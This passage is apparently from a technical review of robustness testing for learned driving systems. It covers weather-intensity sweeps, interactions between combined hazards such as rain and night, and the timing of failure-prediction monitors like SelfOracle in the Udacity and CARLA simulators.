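For a limit of 5 percent, this gives about 26 percent rain for A and 49 percent for B.

Almost all of B's change happens between 50 and 60 percent, so testing at ten evenly spaced levels can only narrow its threshold to that range. Locating it more precisely would require testing additional levels within the range.

The curve also depends on what the experimenter counts. The Udacity program restarts the car after each failure, so one lap can contain several failures. The share of failed laps is the same whether each failed lap contains one failure or ten. The number of failures per lap reflects that difference, but a single difficult bend can add a failure to every lap.

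### One lap per level is too few

For the moderate benchmark, Stocco and colleagues ran the car at ten levels each of rain, fog and snow. They could have plotted failures against intensity for each kind of weather, but instead published their monitors' scores, averaged over the whole benchmark. Grewal and colleagues did the same when they reused the runs. Prazeres lists no figure or table of results by weather level in his dissertation. The three evaluation scripts named in *ASE 2022* calculate how well a monitor predicted failures, not how often the car failed. Anyone who obtained the driving data could still count the failures at each level.

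The resulting curves would be weak, however, because the car drove only one lap at each level. If it fails on a lap with probability p, the chance of n laps in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Laps without a failure | Upper bound on the chance of failure per lap |
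|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single lap in 40 percent rain, clean or failed, therefore reveals little about how often the car fails. At the same level of confidence, one failed lap shows only that the car fails on at least 5 percent of laps.

Driving only one lap per level can also make a gradual change look sudden. Network A in the table above sometimes fails in light rain and sometimes survives heavy rain. If it drove one lap at each of the ten levels, there would be a 51 percent chance that it passed every level up to some point and failed every level beyond it. The experimenter would then see a sharp threshold that does not exist. With three laps per level, the chance of such a split falls to about 1 percent.

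A few laps per level are therefore enough to tell a gradual curve from a sudden one, but showing that failures are rare takes many more. To bound the failure rate at 5 percent for each of the ten levels of rain, fog and snow, the network would need 59 × 30 = 1,770 clean laps. At 90 seconds a lap, that is about 44 hours of driving, which is long but feasible in a simulator.

Repeated laps help only if something varies between them. If the simulator reproduced every raindrop and every delay exactly, all 59 laps would be identical. The bound also applies only to the track the car drove on, so 59 clean laps of the Lake track would not show that the network can handle rain on the Mountain track.

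An experimenter with little time can learn more from each lap by recording the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. A car that strays 20 centimetres in light rain, 50 in medium rain and 90 in heavy rain has not failed, but the increase shows that it gets closer to failing as the rain gets heavier.

### Sweeps in metres and seconds

Recent work in CARLA shows how to handle these problems, though with obstacles and traffic instead of weather. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) built seven sets of driving tests, most of which vary one measured quantity. In the simplest, two parked cars stand on either side of the road, and the gap between them shrinks over twelve steps from 3.64 metres to zero. Each of seven driving systems attempted every width three times, with different surrounding traffic.

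The team found that CARLA does not reproduce a run exactly even with the same random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random choices, so they treat each run as a separate random trial. Where a system sometimes passes and sometimes fails at the same width, they fit a logistic curve and report the width at which passing and failing are equally likely. They estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs and refitting the curve.

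When every narrow gap ends one way and every wide gap ends the other, they fit no curve and report the two neighbouring widths between which the result changes. If a system never crosses one half in the range they tested, they report no boundary. This second rule would also matter in a weather sweep, because a network that still completes most of its laps at 100 percent snow has a threshold beyond the tested range, and any number given for it would be a guess.

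For each system, Bulat and colleagues plot the probability that it tries to pass and the probability that it passes without contact. One learned system, TFv6, stopped trying below a certain width, while another, BridgeDrive, drove on at every width, even when the road was completely blocked. The usual CARLA score can fail to show this difference because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. At the blocked widths, the system SimLingo hit the parked cars in all twelve runs and averaged 52.2 points, while three systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

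A network that only steers, like DAVE-2, cannot stop for thick fog, so raising the weather's intensity step by step gives one curve, which shows how often the car drives off the road. For a car that also controls its speed, the experimenter needs a second curve showing how often it stops. If the test counts only completed laps, a car that sensibly stops in fog too thick to see through gets the same result as one that drives off the road.

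The team's software also tests more closely spaced levels where it predicts the outcome will change. For network B, it would test many rain levels between 50 and 60 percent and few outside that range.

Other benchmarks compare a few separate conditions. Bulat and colleagues contrast their sweeps with Fail2Drive, which pairs each familiar route with a changed version and found that success rates fell by 22.8 percent on average. This comparison shows that performance drops, but not how much change it takes to cause the drop. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, repeats 76 CARLA scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night. The conditions appear to get harder in that order, but the light and the weather change together, so the results cannot show a threshold for either one.

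### Thirty-two disturbances at five levels

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, ran a much broader set of sweeps with a program called PerturbationDrive, which alters each camera image before the network receives it. They searched 2,943 papers and collected 38 kinds of image disturbance, from blur and noise to painted snow. They kept 32, after removing those that made the image meaningless for driving, such as turning it upside down, and zoom blur, which took 95.6 milliseconds per image. At 30 images a second, the program has 33.3 milliseconds for each, and a late image could cause a failure unrelated to the blur itself.

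Each disturbance has five levels, which the researchers set by eye. They strengthened the effect until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last understandable version as level five and divided the range below it into equal steps. The scale is useful because a network that fails at level three has failed on images that a person can still understand. But it relies on the researchers' own judgement, and understanding a picture is easier than steering by it at speed.

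The network was a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and speed. It drove ten hand-designed roads, from straight to very winding, at each level of each disturbance. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Without disturbance, the network completed all ten roads. The team repeated the experiment with a separately trained network in Donkey Car, a simulator of a small radio-controlled car.

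| Painted effect | Roads completed in Udacity, average of five levels | Roads completed in Donkey Car, average of five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Frosted glass | 70% | 94% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |

Painted snow caused 35 failures in 50 drives in one simulator and 2 in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two simulators model the car's movement. The networks had also learned from different images, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The amount of snow at which DAVE-2 fails therefore applies only to the particular trained network and simulator tested.

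The published table shows the trend over the five levels only as small bar charts. Its other figures are averages, with a column labelled as the standard deviation. For fog in Udacity that column reads 228, which is impossible for percentages between 0 and 100. The column does match ten times the variance in the number of failed roads per level:

printed value = 10 × Σ(f − mean)² / 4

Here f is the number of roads failed at one level, and the sum runs over the five levels. This reading lets us recover some of the missing results. Fog caused 23 failures, a mean of 4.6 per level, and the squared differences from that mean must add up to 91.2. The only five whole numbers from 0 to 10 that satisfy both conditions are 0, 0, 4, 9 and 10.

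The calculation does not show which level produced which result, but if thicker fog is harder, the network completed every road at levels one and two, failed on four at level three, on nine at level four and on all ten at level five. The average completion rate of 54 percent does not show this fairly sudden rise in failures. Only level three, at 60 percent, comes close to that average.

For snow, three sets of failure counts fit the published figures. In all three, the network failed on one or two roads at its best snow level and on at least five at every other level. Snow therefore began to cause failures near the bottom of its range, whereas fog had little effect until the middle of its range.

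Two changes to the colours and tones of the image also show that equal averages can come from different results at individual levels. The network completed 52 percent of its Udacity drives both after histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast, and when the program weakened the colours. The printed spread is 32 for histogram equalisation and 187 for weakened colour. By the same calculation, histogram equalisation caused between two and eight failures at every level, while weakened colour caused ten out of ten at its worst level and at most one at its mildest.

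These curves average over different roads, not over repeated laps of one road. The four failures in medium fog could equally mean that the network has a 40 percent chance of failing on any road, or that it always fails on the four most winding roads and never on the rest. In the second case, each road would have its own sudden threshold, and the combined curve would rise more gently only because the thresholds differ. Running each road several times at the same level would distinguish the two cases.

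### Does a threshold carry over to another task?

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of an image as a category such as road, car or building. They measured how well its labelled regions overlapped the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. SegFormer scored 0.66 on undisturbed images. Painted snow lowered its average score only slightly, to 0.64 over the five levels, with a low of 0.56. In fog, its score ranged from 0.67 at the mildest level down to 0.29.

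Snow that stopped DAVE-2 from completing most of its Udacity drives thus had little effect on pixel labelling. The comparison is not strict because the pictures came from different sources, but it suggests that results from one part of a car's software may not predict how another will perform. DAVE-2's steering errors could also build up, whereas SegFormer's errors in one image had no effect on the next.

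### Retraining on disturbed images

A sweep also produces training examples for a network. Lambertenghi and colleagues had the DAVE-2 network drive two new, randomly generated roads while PerturbationDrive disturbed its images at all five levels. A conventional controller with access to the course of the road ran in the background and supplied the correct steering and speed for each image. The researchers then trained the network for one more pass on these examples.

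They then tested it on different roads in the Udacity simulator's own particle weather. They also added four conditions without particles, in which only the sky and the strength of the light change.

| Condition | Roads completed before retraining | Roads completed after retraining | Failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 64% | 78% | 5 → 3 |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 8 → 3 |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 9 → 3 |
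| Fog | 14% | 57% | 12 → 6 |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 6 → 5 |
| Moonshine | 21% | 78% | 11 → 3 |
| Starry | 21% | 78% | 11 → 3 |
| Dark/overcast | 5% (probably 50%) | 85% | 7 → 2 |

The researchers report 15 test roads, but their percentages fit 14. Twelve failures on 15 roads would give a success rate of 20 percent, but the printed rate is 14 percent, which is correct for 14 roads. The 5 percent printed for the dark, overcast sky doesn't match a whole number of roads out of either 14 or 15. Seven failures on 14 roads give 50 percent, so the 5 is probably a misprint for 50. The researchers' statement that retraining raised success by "up to 80%" depends on that figure. With the correction, the gain under the dark sky is about 36 percentage points, and the largest gain is 57 points, in the two night conditions called moonshine and starry.

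Retraining still helped in every condition. In rain, snow, moonshine and starlight, the retrained network failed on three roads, as many as in sunshine. The published totals do not show whether these were the same three roads each time. If they were, the weather had stopped making a difference and the remaining failures came from the shape of the road. Only fog still caused clearly more failures than sunshine. The network failed on two more roads at dawn than in sunshine, but this difference is less certain because each road counts for seven percentage points.

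Some of the improvement is unrelated to weather, since the network also succeeded on two more roads in sunshine. This may be because it had trained on new roads with a reliable controller supplying the correct answers. Measuring the contribution of the disturbances would have required a comparison network trained on the same two training roads with clean images.

The weather was also not entirely new to the retrained network, because PerturbationDrive's effects include painted snow and fog, although these differ from the simulator's particles. The effects do not include rain, yet the network improved by five roads in rain, compared with six each in snow and fog. This suggests that it learned something more general than how to ignore a particular kind of speck.

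The retrained network drove less smoothly in most conditions. In sunshine, its jitter, the change in the car's distance from the lane centre relative to the width of the lane, was 5.20 percent, up from 2.32 percent before retraining. The researchers measured jitter only on roads that the car completed, so the retrained network's figure includes roads on which the original network had failed, and these may have been harder to drive smoothly.

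SegFormer also improved after the team trained it on images with each disturbance at full strength. Its score rose from 0.385 to 0.650 in simulated rain and from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog. Even before retraining, it had scored as well in overcast light and at sunset as in sunshine.

The four light conditions help separate the effect of poor light from that of rain, snow or fog. In the extreme benchmark, only the runs with the day/night cycle alone allow this, and their light changes as the car drives. Before retraining, the network failed on 11 of 14 roads under the moonlit sky and on 5 in sunshine, so poor light alone was enough to cause failures. However, failures did not rise steadily with darkness. Lambertenghi and colleagues list the skies from lightest to darkest as dawn, moonshine, starry and dark/overcast, and the network failed on 6, 11, 11 and 7 roads respectively. With only one set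 of 14 roads, the drop under the darkest sky may be chance. The skies also differ in colour and content as well as brightness. If the drop is real, a logistic curve would describe this network's response to darkness badly, because under that formula more of a hazard never makes driving easier.

### Rain in millimetres an hour

The levels in PerturbationDrive and the percentages in the moderate benchmark have no fixed relation to real weather. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) instead used rain rates in millimetres per hour to test software that relies on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Raindrops can weaken a pulse, distort the measured distance or reflect the pulse back so that there seems to be an object in the air.

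The researchers used a physical model of rain to alter the laser measurements from 123 real driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. Because rain scatters pulses at random, the same rainfall rate can produce many different patterns of errors. A search program tried up to 2,000 sequences of errors per scene, looking for the most likely one that would make the software fail. The software failed if it lost track of another vehicle or placed it more than two metres from its true position. Large errors in predicting where a vehicle would go also counted as failures, but in the main experiment the tracking always failed first.

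| Rain rates available to the search | Scenes with a failure, guided search | Scenes with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 or 15 mm/h | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 20, 30 or 40 mm/h | 51.2% | 25.1% |

Heavier rain made failures easier to find. The percentages give the share of scenes in which a determined search could find a failure, so they do not mean that lidar tracking fails in half of all downpours. With random sampling, the difference between heavy and lighter rain shrank from about 20 percentage points to 3, so much of the gap depends on how hard the researchers looked. The scenes were recordings, so a tracking error could not make the car brake or swerve. Two bands of rain are too few to show whether failures rise gradually or suddenly as rain gets heavier.

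Measuring rain in millimetres an hour is still an advantage. A city's weather records show how many hours a year rainfall exceeds 20 millimetres an hour, so an engineer can estimate how often a car there would face the conditions of the heavier test. Another laboratory can test a different lidar system at the same rain rate. A setting such as "fifty percent rain" allows neither, because it means half of whatever maximum the programmer chose.

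Percentages are even less useful for comparing two kinds of weather. If the moderate benchmark's percentages are shares of the maximum, 50 percent rain is 5,000 particles per second and 50 percent snow is 400. Suppose a network fails at 70 percent rain and at 40 percent snow. This doesn't show that the network copes better with rain, because doubling the maximum rate of snow would lower the 40 percent to 20 without changing the network.

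Measuring rain and snow in millimetres per hour only partly solves this problem, because the same amount of water blocks the view differently as rain and as snow. Visibility in metres would be a better common scale for a camera. At 30 mph, a visibility of 40 metres gives a car a view of the next three seconds of road, whether the obstruction is rain, snow or fog. If the network failed at 40 metres in snow but not until visibility fell to 25 metres in fog, something other than the loss of distant detail must have made snow harder, such as the flicker of flakes from one image to the next.

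Bulat and colleagues used this kind of common scale in two of their tests, in which a car had to turn left through oncoming traffic. They changed the speed of the traffic in one test and the spacing between the cars in the other, but expressed both as the time available to cross. An experimenter can therefore compare a system's thresholds in the two tests directly. For the Udacity weather, an experimenter could similarly measure how far away the road's edge remains visible at each particle rate and label each level with that distance.

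## What do combined extreme conditions reveal, and what do they hide?

A network that can handle heavy rain by day and a clear night may still leave the road on a rainy night. Testing each hazard separately cannot reveal this failure. Testing them together can, but only if the experimenter also tests each one alone and keeps the conditions mild enough for the results to differ.

### Why two hazards can do more harm together

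One reason is that losses of contrast multiply. In the earlier example, darkness cut the difference in brightness between road and grass from 60 to 12, and fog cut it from 60 to 30 at 20 metres. Fog at night would halve the 12 to 6. A network that needs a difference of at least 10 to find the road's edge would find it in darkness or fog alone, but not in both together.

Speed can have a similar effect in a car that controls its own accelerator. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares driving models' plans for recorded street scenes before and after the images are altered to look more like night. After the change, planned speed rose by 16 percent for SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, and by 37 percent for DiffusionDrive.

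A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 needs about 12 metres to brake to a stop. If it drives 16 percent faster in the dark, it needs 17 metres, and if a wet road halves its grip at the original speed, it needs 25. With both changes, it needs 33 metres. If an obstacle becomes visible at 30 metres, the car hits it only when the road is both dark and wet. This calculation leaves out reaction time, and SimLingo's plans never moved a real or simulated car, so the example shows only how an interaction could arise.

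### Measuring the interaction

Two hazards interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. If P is the probability that the car fails on a lap, then

interaction = P(night and rain) − P(night) − P(rain) + P(nominal)

This is the extra harm that rain does at night compared with the harm it does by day. Measuring it takes four tests, known as a two-by-two design. Here is an invented example:

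| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Rain raises the probability of failure by 0.3 during the day and by 0.7 at night, so the interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.4. An experimenter who tested only the rainy night would know that the car fails on 90 percent of laps, but not whether improving its night driving alone would fix the problem.

An interaction of zero means that the two effects add up, not that the hazards act independently. If darkness caused failure on 20 percent of laps and rain on 30 percent, each regardless of the other, the car would fail on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 percent of rainy nights rather than 50 percent, because on some laps both would have caused a failure. The formula would then give −0.06, so independent hazards should produce a small negative value.

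The interaction is also harder to measure than a single failure rate, because it combines the chance variation of four tests. With n laps in each, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(Σ P(1 − P) / n)

where the sum runs over the four tests. In the example, ten laps per test give a margin of 0.42, which is larger than the interaction itself. A hundred laps per test reduce it to 0.13.

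### The same road in all four tests

The four tests must differ only in the two hazards, because other differences can distort the comparison. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), the best object detector scored 21.20 in clear or overcast weather and 33.80 in fog on real recordings from trucks (higher is better). Fog is unlikely to have improved detection. The recordings do not control for the type of scene, so the foggy ones may have contained objects that were easier to detect.

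Test labels can also be misleading. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) lists CARLA settings for producing training images, with a fog density between 5 and 15 in night scenes and below 0.1 in clear scenes. Anyone who used those night settings for the "night alone" test would attribute some of the fog's effect to the dark.

Leaving the interaction out of the analysis also causes errors. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) estimated how much each infraction lowers a car's score in CARLA, where the scoring rules give the correct values. A collision with fixed scenery multiplies the score by 0.65, but for one trained driving system the estimate was 0.54. The equation had no interaction term, so the estimate mixed the collision penalty with the effect of driving outside the lane.

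For each network and track, the SelfOracle runs include all four tests: a sunny day, the day/night cycle, rain, and the cycle with rain. Stocco and colleagues did the same with snow and with fog in place of rain, which gives 27 two-by-two designs across three networks and three tracks. But each test was run only once, the altered sky in the "rain" run already introduces some of the poor light found in the night run, and the heaviest rain may never have fallen in the dark during the combined run.

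### When everything fails

A test can be too harsh to reveal an interaction. Suppose a network never fails in nominal conditions, fails on 60 percent of laps at night and fails on 70 percent in rain. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even if the car fails on every rainy night, the interaction is at most

1 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.3

This is a ceiling effect. The interaction is negative because the failure rate had no room left to rise, not because the hazards partly cancel out. If the hazards had acted independently, failures would have occurred on 88 percent of rainy nights and the interaction would have been −0.42, so a result of −0.3 could mean that they did more harm together than independent hazards would.

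When every lap of a combined test fails, the result also hides the cause. The three invented networks below get the same result on a rainy night.

| Network | Fails at night | Fails in rain | Fails on a rainy night | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | −1 |

Network B needs better night driving and would then probably handle rain as well. Improving only Network C's night driving would not help it on a rainy night. Network A looks safe in every test with a single hazard, so only the combined test exposes its weakness.

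Such a test also cannot rank the networks. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) altered obstacles, signs and road users on 100 familiar CARLA routes, but not the weather. One kind of alteration blocks the road with a wall, which usually has a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The scores of the four models analysed in detail fell from about 100 to 0, so the wall reveals a shared weakness but not which model is safer. Blocking the road with trucks, vans or hay bales was more informative. The score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell by 26.7 percent, and that of PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, by 69.5 percent.

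One way around the ceiling is to record a measure that still varies when every drive fails. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tests three learned driving systems in four CARLA towns they had not trained in. On average, they completed only 14.3, 6.8 and 5.8 percent of their tasks. But the system with the lowest success rate also had the lowest average collision speed, 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. For a network that only steers, the distance driven before leaving the road would serve the same purpose.

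Experimenters can also weaken the hazards. If the network fails on 10 percent of laps at the chosen light level and 15 percent at the chosen rain level, the interaction can be as high as 0.75. Experimenters should run single-hazard sweeps first, because the failure curves show which levels produce those rates.

### One, two and three changes at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) changed up to three of five conditions at once: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes in which a network's commands move the car. Most of their networks learned only from rural roads on dry summer days. They ran 100 episodes per condition. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or just under seven seconds,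 so a slow drift had little time to become a failure.

Averaged over the networks tested, success fell by 31 percent at night, by 7 percent in rain and by 31 percent on urban roads. Night and urban roads together reduced it by 28.6 percent, slightly less than either change alone. If their effects had added up, the drop would have been about 62 percent.

Their results for one network contain a complete two-by-two design. This network steered using image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained image-and-language model.

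| Success rate | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100% | 92.1% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% |

In terms of failure rates, the interaction is 15.2 − 39.4 − 7.9 + 0 = −32.1 percentage points. The same four tests with animals on the road give −33.5 points. A ceiling on the failure rate cannot explain these negative values, because the network still completed most of its urban drives at night.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make the edges of an urban road easier to see at night, but the rain results point to another explanation. On urban roads by day, the same network succeeded in 80.7 percent of drives in rain but only 60.6 percent in dry weather. Street lights cannot explain that gap, and rain is unlikely to raise the success rate by 20 points. Because VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, the dry, rainy and night-time drives may show different roads, and the dry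 urban road may have been the hardest. If so, the negative interaction reflects differences between the roads more than the effect of darkness.

This result also weakens one practical argument for combined tests, which is that one harsh test could replace two milder ones because a network that passes with two hazards should also pass with either one alone. Testing only on urban roads at night would have missed the much higher failure rate on urban roads by day.

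The largest drop Mallak and Maalouf report for a pair of changes was 81 percent, when the season changed from spring to summer and the time from day to night. They take this as a case of two changes doing more harm together than separately. The comparison is uncertain because it comes from training on spring data, whereas most of their networks trained on summer data. The spring-trained network they describe had learned from only five recordings and was their weakest on average when they compared training conditions. A fair test would measure that network's drop for the new season alone and for night alone.

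The number of changes is also a poor measure of difficulty. The BLIP-2 network averaged 89.0 percent success after one change, 87.6 after two and 89.8 after three. Conditions with three changes can still be easy: on rural winter roads with snow and animals, the network succeeded 98.7 percent of the time. It is far too slow for a real car, though, because it needs more than two seconds to process each image.

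Mallak and Maalouf's table of results for individual conditions includes rain and night, but not rain at night. Testing every combination of their scenes, seasons, weather types, times of day and road users would take 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 tests, but an experimenter with a specific concern, such as rain at night, needs only four of them.

### Current driving models in CARLA

Recent closed-loop studies have used CARLA's separate settings for rain, fog and the sun to test several kinds of driving model, but they rarely run all four tests.

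*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) tests CILRS, an older network that controls steering, throttle and brake. The network drove in heavy fog and in night-time glare, both in the town where it had trained and in a new one. With an ordinary camera at night, it succeeded on 55.1 percent of drives in the familiar town and 50.8 percent in the new one. Combining the camera image with a thermal one, without retraining the network, raised success to 94.2 and 91.5 percent. The new town therefore made much less difference than the quality of the image. Testing fog and night separately avoids confusing their effects, but it doesn't show how they interact.

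*LANTERN* (2026), a test suite for driving models that use language, has 24 pairs of closed-loop routes in each of five conditions: a clear day, a cloudy day, a wet day, light rain and dusk. It has no night routes. Several weather settings change together between conditions. From a clear day to light rain, the rain rises from 0 to 25 on CARLA's scale of 100, while cloudiness rises from 5 to 85 and road wetness from 0 to 80. This doesn't affect the suite's main comparison, because both routes in a pair have identical weather. But if a model drove worse in light rain than on a clear day, it would be hard to tell whether the falling rain was the cause.

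The recorded driving data in *LANTERN* do include nights, and come close to a two-by-two design:

| | Cloudiness | Rain | Wetness | Fog | Sun's height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy day | 80 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 35° |
| Wet day | 75 | 35 | 70 | 10 | 30° |
| Clear night | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −20° |
| Rainy night | 90 | 35 | 80 | 15 | −15° |

The rain is equally strong by day and at night. Closed-loop drives with the same four settings, on one set of routes and with the fog held at 5, would give a reasonable estimate of how rain and darkness interact.

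*VLM-CASE* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to adapt a car's safety margins to its surroundings, describes tests of single and combined hazards. One group of drives changes only the grip of the road, with friction coefficients of 0.8 for a dry surface, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow. A second group changes only visibility, with the car following another vehicle on a clear day, a foggy day, and clear nights with strong, partial or no lighting. A third group combines hazards, such as a wet road in heavy rain on a partly lit night. In that group the vehicle ahead also brakes hard to a stop, so the task changes along with the weather, and one can't subtract the results of the first two groups from those of the third.

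| Closed-loop tests | Light alone | Weather or road surface alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* | Night glare | Heavy fog | None |
| *LANTERN* | Dusk, with some cloud | Light rain and wet roads, with cloud | None |
| *VLM-CASE* | Clear night | Foggy day; wet or snowy surface | Rain at night, in a different task |
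| Mallak and Maalouf (VISTA, not CARLA) | Night | Rain | Night with a new scene, season or road user |

Many current models have already been trained on the kinds of weather used in CARLA tests. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the official training data for Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark, cover 23 weather conditions. The CARLA data for *AppleVLM* (2026), a vision-language driving model, include three strengths of rain, as well as noon, sunset and night. A good score on a rainy night would show only that such a model can drive in conditions like those it learned from, whereas the Udacity tests were built to measure how a model handles unfamiliar weather.

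In tests on recorded images, single hazards affect newer models to very different degrees. In *RoboDriveVLM*, a vision-language planner's path was off by an average of 0.39 metres on unaltered images. Mild and medium darkness raised this error only to 0.41 and 0.42 metres, but strong darkness raised it to 0.88. The strongest fog raised it to 0.47 and the strongest snow to 0.45. If these figures carried over to closed-loop driving, a combined test with the strongest darkness would mainly measure the effect of darkness, whatever precipitation the experimenter added.

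Earlier studies also changed several conditions at once. Mallak and Maalouf trace separate tests for new towns and new weather to CARLA's original 2017 benchmark, and a comparison of weather with traffic density to the 2019 NoCrash benchmark. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes later studies that train in mild conditions, such as a clear or cloudy noon, and test in harsh ones, such as heavy rain or sunset. One study trained a network on late evenings and tested it at clear noon or in hard rain. If the hard rain fell by day, the study lacked a test of hard rain in the evening, which is needed to calculate the interaction between rain and time of day.

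### Could anyone see the road?

An experimenter learns little about a network from its failure in a combined test if the image no longer shows where the road goes. Before counting the failure as a weakness, the experimenter should check that some driver could have succeeded with the same information.

Gerstenecker and colleagues check their routes with an expert program that reads object positions directly from the simulator. It completed 95.3 percent of the altered routes without an infraction, so most are clearly drivable. The same check would not work for weather, because a program that does not use the camera would drive through completely opaque fog as easily as through sunshine. Similarly, the thermal-camera results show that the routes are drivable with an extra sensor, but not that the ordinary image contains enough information.

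A better check is whether the road can still be recovered from the camera image. *IAF-Net* (2026) describes a network that marks which pixels belong to the road. In CARLA, on a foggy night with heavy rain, it scored 94.79 percent on a measure that combines the share of the road it found with the share of its marked pixels that were road. Even with all three hazards, most of the road could be recovered from the image, so the image would not explain a driving network's failure in those scenes. The retraining experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for the Udacity simulator, because their retrained network completed as many roads under two of the night skies as in sunshine.

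The simplest check is to have a person drive the lap seeing only what the network receives, at the same crop and resolution. For real recordings, *ObsDriveBench* (2026) adds labels for what the camera, lidar and radar can each observe in bad weather. Such labels would let an experimenter separate failures where the hazard was visible from failures where the sensor could no longer detect it.

The car in the extreme benchmark may have had no headlights, and a person might also struggle on an unlit mountain road without them. A night run with headlights would separate the network's weakness in the dark from the effect of lacking equipment that every road car has.

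### Does the combination occur?

In *SCOPE*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) used CARLA to make 17,600 frames of synthetic sensor data for cars that share what they detect. The data contain three strengths of rain, from 10 to 40 millimetres an hour, and three of fog. The researchers left out fog at night, which the extreme benchmark includes, because they considered it "less likely".

They give no figures for this judgement, and it is open to doubt, since one common kind of fog forms as the ground cools overnight. Their dataset also limits the number of versions of each scenario, which is sensible but can remove the test needed to measure how rain and darkness interact. Every scenario has sunny, daytime rain and daytime fog versions, but only one night version, which is either clear or rainy. Experimenters can therefore compare rainy and clear nights only across different scenarios.

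Researchers who rebuild real scenes don't have to guess which combinations of conditions are plausible. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates real intersections and traffic in CARLA, including the weather and time of day, so a rainy night in such a test has happened at least once. But the same traffic rarely recurs on a clear day, a rainy day and a clear night, so the experimenter still has to change the light and rain artificially to find the cause of a failure.

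Moderate tests can also be implausible. The moderate benchmark puts snow at full strength under a sunny sky, which is less plausible than snow under a dark one. That is acceptable in an experiment meant to isolate the effect of snow. It becomes a problem only when someone presents the failure rate as an estimate of how often cars would crash.

Tests in conditions too severe for any driver can also be useful, because a car can run into dense fog after it has set off and must recognise when it can no longer see well enough to continue. The correct result in such a test is a controlled stop. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that current models often lack this kind of fallback when the road is blocked. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) suggests that training can improve it. Its model was trained on situations from its own driving, taken from just before an expert would have had to take over. It slowed down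 and stopped at fully blocked roads, where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The CARLA benchmark used for training did not include that exact situation.

DAVE-2 only steers, so it cannot pass such a test. Its failure shows that another part of the car must decide when to stop. For models that control speed, the score should also penalise needless stops. Otherwise, a car that stayed still in light drizzle would get full marks.

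## How can a monitor warn before the car leaves the road?

Stocco and colleagues built both weather benchmarks to test monitors, the programs that warn of a coming failure. Testing a monitor requires data from the seconds before the car leaves the road, not just the moment it does, so the researchers kept the camera images from every run and later checked whether each monitor would have warned in time. No warning stopped or slowed the car during these runs, so the results show how often a warning would have come, but not how often it would have prevented the failure.

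### What counts as a timely warning

Stocco and colleagues required their monitor, SelfOracle, to raise its alarm within a window of 30 images that ended 50 images before the failure. At 10 to 12 images a second, those last 50 images would give a human driver or a backup system 4 to 5 seconds to act. The researchers ignored the 60 images after each failure to give the car time to settle back on the road.

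For ThirdEye, Stocco and colleagues instead examined one-second windows between one and three seconds before each failure. They cite studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash, which need half a second to three seconds, and earlier Udacity work that judged three seconds enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. At that speed, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. *EvoEye* (2026), a collision monitor for Baidu's Apollo driving system, also uses a three-second horizon.

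### SelfOracle: rebuilding the image

SelfOracle relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. In the version that Stocco and colleagues later compared with ThirdEye, the code is only two numbers long. The autoencoder trains on nominal images alone, so it learns to rebuild sunny roads and does worse on anything else. The warning score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

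d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²

W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum covers every pixel in every channel.

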